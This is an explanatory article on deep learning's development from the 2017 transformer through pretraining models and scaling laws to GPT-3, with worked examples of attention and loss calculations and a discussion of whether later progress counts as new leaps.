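# Deep learning from the transformer (2017) to GPT-3 (2020), and whether the leaps have continued

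## What is the dispute about, and what counts as a leap?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote down. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design that relates all the words of a text to one another at once. Several groups then trained transformers on very large amounts of ordinary text, a first stage called pretraining, and found that the resulting models did well at many language tasks. In May 2020, OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task from a few examples typed into its prompt.

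The disputed claim is that no comparable advance has come since. On this view, the chatbots, coding assistants and image generators of later years mostly apply what researchers knew by 2020, with more chips and money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expressed this view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, saying that research had driven the field from 2012 to 2020 and scaling from 2020 to 2025. Those who disagree often point to how fast better models appear. Almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, according to *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever?*, while OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 only about three and a half months after its predecessor, o1.

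Both statements can be true, because one concerns the source of the gains and the other their speed. The doubters don't generally deny that models keep improving. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that enlarging models will stop working soon, but also describes leading researchers who consider that route a dead end. There is similar confusion in the replies to *We have achieved noob gains in AI*, a 2022 essay by a doctoral student who thought AI research was slowing down. Gwern, known for his essays on scaling, objected that the student was redefining progress to exclude the rapid arrival of much more powerful systems. The student replied, "I meant progress of research innovations."

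### Basic terms

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers so that each layer's results feed the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network in which the first layers might detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

The adjustable numbers in a network are called its parameters. A formula that estimates the price of a flat at €4,000 per square metre plus €20,000 has two. Large language models have hundreds of billions or more.

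Training sets the parameters. The computer makes an estimate, compares it with the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next example. If the formula estimates €300,000 for a 70-square-metre flat that sold for €320,000, both parameters go up a little. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, which here could be the €20,000 gap.

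A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the United States Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". To write, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "she put the kettle on the stove". A model that gave "stove" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that point (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), and a model that gave it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0.

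Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a toy model with one million parameters trained on 20 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues report that pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

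A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. One example is MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students from 2021. According to figures collected in *Stephen McAleese's Shortform* (McAleese, 2024), models of that year such as GPT-3 solved about 7% of the problems, and a doctoral student at Berkeley solved about 75%. A forecast from the time predicted that models would solve about 50% in mid-2025 and 80% by 2028. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024.

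### Three meanings of progress

Progress can mean new ideas, such as new ways of building, training or using a network. The transformer was one, since it replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time. How many new ideas have come since depends partly on how finely one divides them. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet (an image-recognition network of 2012), the transformer and large language models. Someone who believes that discovery stalled after GPT-3 could accept that list and still regard large language models as the transformer made bigger.

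A leap can also mean training that takes less compute. An essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. Researchers call the factor saved a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that matching AlexNet's results took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012.

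A compute saving of this kind does not necessarily produce a better model than those that already exist. The clearest case is distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a Google language model, with 3% of the training compute. But Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot by itself improve on the best models, because the teacher has to exist first. A saving also does not have to come from a new idea in the narrow sense. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured gain to better training text, some of which was just filtered more carefully.

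The remaining meaning of "leap" is an improvement in what the best available model can do. This is the kind of leap that users notice and most newspaper reports cover. Models' abilities improve with new ideas and cheaper training, but also with more spending.

A leap is a large advance in a short time. The advance may be in ideas, training efficiency or ability, so it should be clear which kind is meant.

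### An invented example

Suppose that on some benchmark, models built with method A gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, scoring 10 points at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 20 at 10²⁰, and so on. In year 1 a university group publishes method B, which gains 15 points for every tenfold increase. The group has only enough compute for 10¹⁹ FLOP, and with that much compute B also scores 10 points, so nobody switches. A large company keeps building larger models with A until it adopts B in year 4.

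| Year | New idea published | Company's training compute | Method the company uses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Method B | 10²⁰ FLOP | A | 20 |
| 2 | None | 10²¹ FLOP | A | 30 |
| 3 | None | 10²² FLOP | A | 40 |
| 4 | None | 10²² FLOP | B | 55 |

Between years 1 and 3 the score doubles with no new idea, entirely because the company uses a hundred times more compute. In year 4 the score jumps by 15 points on the same budget. A newspaper might well report this as a new breakthrough, although the breakthrough happened three years earlier.

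Training efficiency does not track either of the other two. To score 40, the company needs 10²² FLOP with A and 10²¹ with B, a tenfold saving. B saves nothing at 10 points but cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 32 at 55 points, so the value of the idea depends on how large a model the company plans to train.

Real cases somewhat resemble this. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that researchers had invented 25 years earlier and then set aside as impractical. *We have achieved noob gains in AI* roughly estimates that the chip that ran it may have been a million times better for the purpose than what the inventors had. For a more recent case, Epoch AI's essay suggests that training on human ratings and training in step-by-step reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), and became important only at the size of GPT-4 and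 GPT-5.

Anyone counting important ideas in 2026 will therefore tend to underrate recent years, because some methods that will look important in 2030 may already exist in papers that few people have read. Lu and colleagues worry about a shortage of ideas, but they think the seeds of the next breakthrough are almost certainly in the field already. However, the same reasoning could explain away any shortage, so it is weak until someone can identify the seeds.

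### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer |
| 2018 | OpenAI and Google publish GPT and BERT, two early pretrained transformers |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 |
| 2025 | AI systems solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level |
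| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, the training that follows pretraining |

GPT-3 came 35 months after the transformer. October 2026 is 77 months after GPT-3, so a fair comparison has to allow for the later period being more than twice as long. The choice of baseline also matters, because whoever picks the richest three years in a field's history will usually find the next three disappointing, even if the average pace has not changed. But far more people and money go into AI now than in 2017, so an equal number of discoveries would mean fewer per researcher.

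### Which evidence bears on which meaning

The history of methods is one kind of evidence about new ideas. A historian can identify the components of a current model, find out when each first appeared and ask how much of the design a researcher in 2020 would have recognised. This requires judgement, because nearly every method builds on earlier ones and people disagree about how much a method must change to count as new.

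Counting new ideas avoids some of that judgement but has other problems. Lu and colleagues treated nouns in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 as ideas. They counted a noun as a new idea the first time it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. The method covers a whole discipline, which is more than any historian could read. But it gives a passing fashion the same weight as the transformer, and it can miss a discovery named with an existing word. Such a count is better evidence about the variety of research than about the size of any one advance.

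Training efficiency is the easiest of the three to test by experiment. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. This let them tie a saving to a particular change. However, the transformers in their runs across different scales had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the invented example shows why results at that size may not carry over to large models.

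The alternative is to compare models that companies have already released and see how much less compute the later ones needed for a similar score. This includes large models, but a few odd pairs can badly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4. It performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that pair as the trend, as Epoch AI's essay does to show the danger, would mean that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹² a year, or about 244 million. More likely, one company was better at training than the other at the time.

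Abilities can be measured with benchmarks, with indices that combine many benchmarks, and with time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. All these measures can overstate what models can do. USCC warns that a high score does not always carry over to real use, especially when a test is narrow or easy to game. Sutskever, who works in the industry, suspects something similar. He told Patel that when companies design new training tasks, they take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on.

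A rising score also doesn't show what caused the improvement. Comparing models with equal training compute helps narrow down the cause. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of subjects. Something other than a bigger training run must explain that difference. It could be a better design, cleaner data or learning from a larger model, but the two scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

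## What did the transformer change in 2017?

At the start of 2017, most leading machine translation systems were recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. The transformer did not have to do this during training, which later made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

### How an LSTM reads a sentence

Each word enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A recurrent network also keeps a vector called the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. At each step t, it computes a new state hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) from the previous state hₜ₋₁ and the current word's vector xₜ. By the end of "she put the kettle on", the network has applied f five times, and the final state has to hold everything that matters from all five words.

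Such a network has trouble learning connections between distant words. If the first word of a text should affect the prediction of the fiftieth, the correction made in training has to pass back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, only about 0.5% of the correction is left after 50 steps, so the network barely learns the connection.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) reduces this problem. As lecture slides from Stanford (2026) explain, a plain recurrent network constantly rewrites its state, while an LSTM has a separate memory that it adds to. In outline:

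new memory = (keep gate × old memory) + (write gate × new content)

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each word. A keep gate that stayed at 0.99 would preserve about 61% of the correction over 50 steps.

The distance between words still matters in a recurrent network, though. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a post on Google's research blog, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The network can settle the meaning of "bank" only after processing every word between "bank" and "river", and the more steps a decision needs, the harder it is to learn.

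The other problem is speed. The network cannot start on word 50 until it has finished word 49, but the chips that train neural networks are fast because they do thousands of calculations at the same time. Engineers can partly get around this by processing many sentences at once, but that has limits. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, said in *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, that with a single example the chip spends 99% of its time fetching parameters from memory. With many examples, he said, the intermediate results fill the memory, which restricts the size of the model and the length of the text.

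### Attention before the transformer

Early neural translation systems joined two recurrent networks. An encoder summarized the source sentence, and a decoder wrote the translation from that summary. The summary had a fixed size, however long the sentence was. A tutorial on NVIDIA's developer site points out that this is odd compared with a zip file, which grows roughly in line with the original.

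Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the encoder's states for every source word and let the decoder use them all through a mechanism called attention. Before the decoder writes a word, a small network scores how well each source position matches the decoder's current state. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the encoder's states. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", so when the system translated the phrase, it matched "zone" with "Area" and then moved back through the other two words.

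Bahdanau and his co-authors tested attention on 3,003 English sentences using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Without attention, quality fell steeply as sentences got longer. In one example, the network without attention changed a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker" to one based on his state of health, while the network with attention translated the sentence correctly. An older phrase-based system did better overall, scoring 33.3 against 28.5 for the best attention model, but it had also learned from an extra 418 million words of single-language text.

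Dzmitry Bahdanau was an intern at the time. According to SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, he arrived one morning with the idea and sketched it on paper, and Cho immediately sensed that it would work. Their system was still recurrent at both ends, so it had to process text in order.

### Attention without recurrence

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent networks and used attention alone to carry information between words. Its network applies attention within a single sentence as well as between the source and the translation. Self-attention is attention within one text.

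The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then updates each word in four steps.

1. It takes the dot product of the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, including its own. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are similar.)
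2. It divides each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key.
3. It applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
4. It multiplies each word's value by the resulting weight and adds them up.

If the queries, keys and values of all the words are stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

Suppose the sentence is "the river bank" and the network is updating "bank", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 1). Keys have four entries here, so √dₖ = 2. Values have two entries, which for illustration stand for "to do with water" and "to do with money". (The numbers in a real network rarely have such tidy meanings.)

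| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 8) |

The weights are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The weighted sum of the values is about (7.1, 2.0). This step changes the vector for "bank" from mostly related to money to mostly related to water.

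Without the division by 2, "river" would have had a weight of 0.87. The effect is much stronger with longer keys. If the entries of queries and keys are random with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ, so with 64 entries a typical score is around 8 or −8. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one word, and small changes to the scores hardly alter the result. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves the model too little signal to learn from, and added the division to prevent it.

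In a transformer layer, the calculation for "bank" doesn't use that layer's results for "the" or "river", so a chip can update all three words at once. An LSTM has to process the words in order because it calculates each state from the previous one.

### The rest of the network

A single round of attention produces only one weighted average per word, which blurs together information from different places. The transformer therefore runs several rounds, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The standard model had eight heads with 64 entries each, which together took about as much computation as one head with 512. The BLEU score was 0.9 points below the best setting with one head and 0.4 points below it with 32. The attention weights suggest that heads learned different tasks. In one sentence, two heads linked "its" sharply to the words it referred to.

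Attention on its own takes no account of word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same vector for each word, because a dot product doesn't depend on where the words stand. Vaswani and colleagues fixed this by adding a position encoding to each word's vector, made of sine and cosine waves:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos/10000^(2i/512)) and PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos/10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the word's position and i numbers the pairs of entries. The fastest wave repeats about every six words and the slowest about every 60,000, so together they work a bit like the hands of a clock. "Attention Is All You Need" also reports nearly identical results when the encodings are learned during training.

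After attention, each word's vector goes separately through a feed-forward layer. The layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to expand it from 512 entries to 2,048, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to shrink it back to 512. Despite the paper's title, "Attention Is All You Need", these layers hold more of the standard model's 65 million parameters than attention does, about 25 million compared with about 19 million.

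Each attention or feed-forward step also has a residual connection, where the network adds the step's input to its output. This gives corrections in training a more direct route to the early layers. The network then rescales the sum to keep the numbers in a steady range.

The encoder and decoder each stack six layers of this kind. The decoder also has an attention step that takes its keys and values from the encoder, much as Bahdanau and colleagues had done, and a mask that sets the scores of later words to minus infinity so that their weights become zero. Because the correct translation is already known during training, the decoder can learn to predict all of its words at once, and the mask keeps each prediction from using the word being predicted or any after it. The trained model still translates new sentences one word at a time.

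### How it compares with a recurrent network

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrence on three measures. In the table, n is the number of words and d is the length of each word's vector. The last two rows give the approximate number of operations for d = 512.

| | Self-attention | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in order | Constant | Grows with n |
| Longest path between two words | Constant | Grows with n |
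| Operations per layer | About n² × d | About n × d² |
| With 50 words | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| With 5,000 words | 12.8 billion | 1.3 billion |

Self-attention takes less arithmetic for a sentence but more for a long document, because it compares every word with every other. The table also leaves out the feed-forward layers, whose arithmetic grows with n × d², so a full transformer layer saves much less than the table suggests, even on short sentences. The larger advantages are the short path between distant words and the ability to run the work in parallel.

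Two earlier translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, already processed all positions in parallel. They used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words in overlapping windows, so the number of steps needed to connect two words still grew with the distance between them.

### The translation results

The researchers trained on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs, and tested on a standard set of news articles. They used one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 chips. The "base" model trained for 12 hours and the "big" model, with 213 million parameters, for three and a half days.

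| System | English–German BLEU | Compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE, the best earlier single model | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble (several models combined) | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
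| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is the stronger of the two. The base model beat every earlier system while using about a sixth of the training compute of the best earlier single model. The big model used slightly more compute than that earlier model and scored 2.4 points higher.

In French, the base model did worse than the earlier systems in the table. The paper gives two scores for the big model. The abstract and the results table give 41.8, which is higher than the score of any earlier system, but the text gives 41.0, which would put it behind the ConvS2S ensemble. The abstract claims only the best result for a single model, which is true with either score. The big model used about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single model.

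Jakob Uszkoreit, another of the inventors, later said on the podcast What's Your Problem? that they had reached the best score with about ten times less training compute. In the paper's figures, the saving depends on the comparison. The big model, which had the best scores, used about a fiftieth of the compute of the best earlier ensemble in French. In German it used about a third of the compute of the best earlier ensemble, and no less than the best single model. The researchers estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip, so a network that left its chips idle half the time would appear to use twice as much compute as it did.

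The results also do not isolate the effect of dropping recurrence, because the rival systems came from other papers and differed in many ways. Vaswani and colleagues did vary parts of their own design. Cutting the layers from six to two, for example, lowered the score on a separate set of German sentences from 25.8 to 23.7. But none of the variants included a recurrent network. Measuring what the architecture alone saves would require training an LSTM and a transformer under the same conditions.

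### What the inventors expected

"Attention Is All You Need" made fairly modest claims. It presented the transformer as a better and faster way to translate, with some evidence that it would work on other tasks. That evidence came from parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into its grammatical parts. A transformer with little adjustment scored 92.7 out of 100. The paper reported that only one earlier system had done better, but its table lists two, at 93.0 and 93.3.

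"Attention Is All You Need" outlined plans to apply the transformer to images, audio and video, and to find ways to handle long inputs by restricting attention to nearby positions. So the breadth of the transformer's later use was not entirely a surprise. Aidan Gomez, a co-author, said at a 2024 NVIDIA-hosted panel that the ambition to process every type of data "was there on day zero".

"Attention Is All You Need" doesn't propose pretraining, though Bahdanau and colleagues had mentioned in 2014 that one might pretrain an encoder on text in a single language. Vaswani and colleagues noted that bigger models did better, "as expected", but their largest was hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3. Shazeer told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by how cheaply people could adapt one expensively trained transformer to many problems. He thought this approach took off with BERT.

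Other researchers initially saw the transformer as a useful improvement in translation. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey, covered it under the heading "Parallelized Attention" and emphasised its shorter training time. Google Translate began using transformers in 2018, according to an NBC Chicago interview with co-author Illia Polosukhin, but the technology did not reach a broad public until ChatGPT.

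### How much of it was new?

Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence, according to a note in the paper. Ashish Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models. Shazeer joined after hearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention, and he contributed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the position encodings. Some of the design came from removing parts. Llion Jones recalled at the 2024 panel that the team had begun doing this to see how much worse the model would get, and "to our surprise it started getting better".

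Most of the components already existed in some form, as the paper's references show.

| Component | Before the transformer | In the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from translation to source | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Kept |
| Self-attention | In use by 2016, usually alongside a recurrent network | Replaced the recurrent network |
| Dot-product scores | Common | Divided by √dₖ |
| Multiple heads | No direct predecessor cited | Introduced |
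| Residual connections | Image recognition | Kept |
| Position encodings | ConvS2S, 2017 | New sine and cosine version |

Even attention without recurrence had a precedent in a 2016 model, co-authored by Uszkoreit, that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Vaswani and colleagues claimed only that theirs was the first such model to turn one sequence into another, as translation systems do.

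Attention had been available for three years before the 2017 paper, but it took a further idea to see that the recurrent network was unnecessary. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes the work between 2015 and 2017 as mostly modifying attention or applying it to different tasks. Some researchers think the original work on attention deserves more of the credit. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who was surprised that the 2017 paper gets about 100 times more notice than the one that introduced the mechanism.

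At the panel, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and the transformer to internal combustion. The industrial revolution could have run on steam, he said, "but it would just have been a pain". On that view, the transformer was mainly a leap in training efficiency, and recurrent networks might have reached similar abilities with more compute, though nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of GPT-3 to find out.

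By a strict standard of novelty, the transformer contained one bold simplification and a few new components. Someone who dismisses the methods that came after GPT-3 as recombinations of older ideas would have to say much the same of the transformer, unless they judge an idea by how much it changes what researchers can train.

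## What was new at each step from the transformer to GPT-3?

The transformer made it practical to train large networks on a lot of text, but its inventors trained theirs mainly on pairs of translated sentences, which are fairly scarce. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers learned to train on ordinary text instead and to apply the same network to many tasks. They also made the networks far larger. The earliest of these steps, ELMo and ULMFiT, still used LSTMs.

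| Step | Date | Size | Training text | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Early 2018 | 2 LSTM layers in each direction | About 30 million sentences | Raised a question-answering score from 81.1 to 85.8 |
| ULMFiT | Early 2018 | 3 LSTM layers | 103 million words of Wikipedia | Cut errors on film reviews from 5.9% to 4.6% |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 100 million parameters | Books | Adapted to many tasks without a separate design for each |
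| BERT | October 2018 | 300 million | Books and Wikipedia | 69.0 on SuperGLUE, with fine-tuning |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | 55 on CoQA, without fine-tuning |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Web pages | 84.6% on Winogrande, with fine-tuning |
| Scaling laws | January 2020 | Up to 1.5 billion | Up to 23 billion tokens | Loss falls about 16% for every tenfold increase in parameters |
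| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 71.8 on SuperGLUE, without fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on examples of one task. SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tests, CoQA tests question answering in a conversation, and Winogrande tests whether a model can identify which word a pronoun refers to.

### Pretraining with LSTMs

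In 2017, a researcher building a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative would usually train most of a neural network from scratch on labelled reviews. The network might start with word vectors learned from other text, but each word had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan".

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo, which gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. They trained one LSTM to predict the next word from the words before it, and another to predict the previous word from the words after it. They then froze both networks and used them to process the text for other tasks. For each word, ELMo combines the results of the different layers:

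ELMo vector = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀ is the word's initial vector, and h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two LSTM layers. The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the total. The system for the new task learns these four numbers and receives the ELMo vector as an extra input.

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing systems for six tasks and beat the best earlier single model on all of them. The largest gain in points was on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. The smallest was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.7%.

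Earlier systems also took word vectors from a pretrained network, but only from its top layer. ELMo's main novelty was using every layer, which accounted for little of the gain. In a separate SQuAD test, the score was 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with the top layer alone and 85.2 with all layers.

ELMo still needed a separate system for each task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, kept the whole pretrained network and fine-tuned it. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

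1. Train a language model on Wikipedia.
2. Continue training it to predict words in the kind of text the task uses, such as film reviews.
3. Add two small layers that output a category, and train on labelled examples.

The language model was an existing LSTM, and the idea of fine-tuning a language model dated from at least 2015. But the 2015 method needed millions of documents from the target field to work well. Howard and Ruder thought the problem was that researchers didn't know how to do the training. When fine-tuned on few examples, a network tended to memorise them and forget what it had learned in pretraining.

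They solved this by controlling how fast each part of the network changed. Each layer learned 2.6 times more slowly than the layer above it, so the early layers, which hold the most general knowledge, changed least. The overall learning rate rose briefly and then fell slowly. In the final stage, they first trained only the last layer, then added the others one at a time.

With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews. So the benefits of pretraining did not depend on the transformer, although LSTMs would have been slow to train at the sizes of later models.

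### GPT-1 and BERT

GPT-1's main components already existed, and what was new was joining the two lines of work. OpenAI took the decoder half of the transformer, which already had a mask to hide later words, trained it to predict the next token in books, and then fine-tuned it for each task. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the network as having 12 layers.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, credits ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT with removing the need for a separate architecture for each task. Researchers could then improve a single network and expect better results on many tasks.

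BERT used the encoder half of the transformer and a different training task. Google's researchers hid some of the words in a text and trained the network to fill them in. In "she put the ___ on the stove", a network that reads from left to right has to guess the missing word from "she put the", while BERT can also use "on the stove". ELMo had also used both directions, but with two networks that each read only one way.

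This made BERT good at tasks such as classifying a sentence or finding an answer in a passage. It was less suited to writing text, because the words to the right don't exist yet. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning*, BERT's success started a "gold rush" of ever larger language models.

BERT still needed many labelled examples. The larger BERT model scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning on about 125,000 of them.

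### GPT-2 and T5

GPT-2 was a larger version of GPT-1. OpenAI's researchers wanted it to do tasks without any fine-tuning, just by continuing a text. For example, if a passage ends with a question and "A:", the most likely continuation is an answer.

This partly worked. GPT-2 could translate a little between English and French, even though a filter had left only 10 megabytes of French in its training text. But it scored 55 on CoQA, more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned system as of 2020, and correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-2, called such results "far inferior to fine-tuning".

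T5, from Google, also treated every task as text, but kept fine-tuning. To classify a review, it wrote the word "positive" or "negative". It used both halves of the original transformer and learned by restoring missing pieces of text, a variation on BERT's method. Its developers compared many ways of pretraining and found that restoring text worked better than predicting the next word when the model was then fine-tuned. So in late 2019 the evidence favoured BERT's approach over GPT-2's for anyone who mainly wanted high scores.

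Other companies trained models with 8 billion and 17 billion parameters. The larger model scored only 1.5 points higher than the smaller one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues quote critics who concluded from this that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

### The scaling laws

By January 2020, it was clear that larger models were usually better, but not by how much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. When the data was plentiful and training continued until the loss had nearly stopped falling, the results fitted a simple formula:

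L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

L is the loss per token and N is the number of parameters, not counting those that turn tokens and positions into vectors. N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. This relationship is called a power law because the loss depends on N raised to a fixed power.

To find the effect of ten times more parameters, divide the new loss by the old one:

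L(10N)/L(N) = (1/10)^0.076 ≈ 0.84

Multiplying the parameters by ten reduces the loss by about 16%, whatever the starting size, and doubling them reduces it by about 5%. The table below applies the formula to four sizes. The last column gives e⁻ᴸ, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Parameters | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 6% |
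| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

The last two rows go beyond the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. Under the formula, halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text. With the same number of parameters, LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but later words less well. This is better evidence for the transformer's advantage than the 2017 translation results because both kinds of network were trained on the same data, although networks with the same number of parameters don't necessarily use the same amount of compute.

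The loss also followed power laws in the amount of data (with an exponent of 0.095) and in training compute (0.050, with the best model size for each amount of compute). These results suggested that with ten times more compute, one should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. Training a model until it stopped improving was also wasteful. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped early, could reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

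*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. A later study of a model called Chinchilla recommended much more text for a given model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the Chinchilla study counted parameters differently from the earlier one.

Researchers had already found power laws in machine learning, including one in 2001 between data and performance. Kaplan and colleagues added a much wider range of sizes, formulas that combined several factors, and a plan for using compute. A company could now estimate a very expensive model's loss by training cheap ones.

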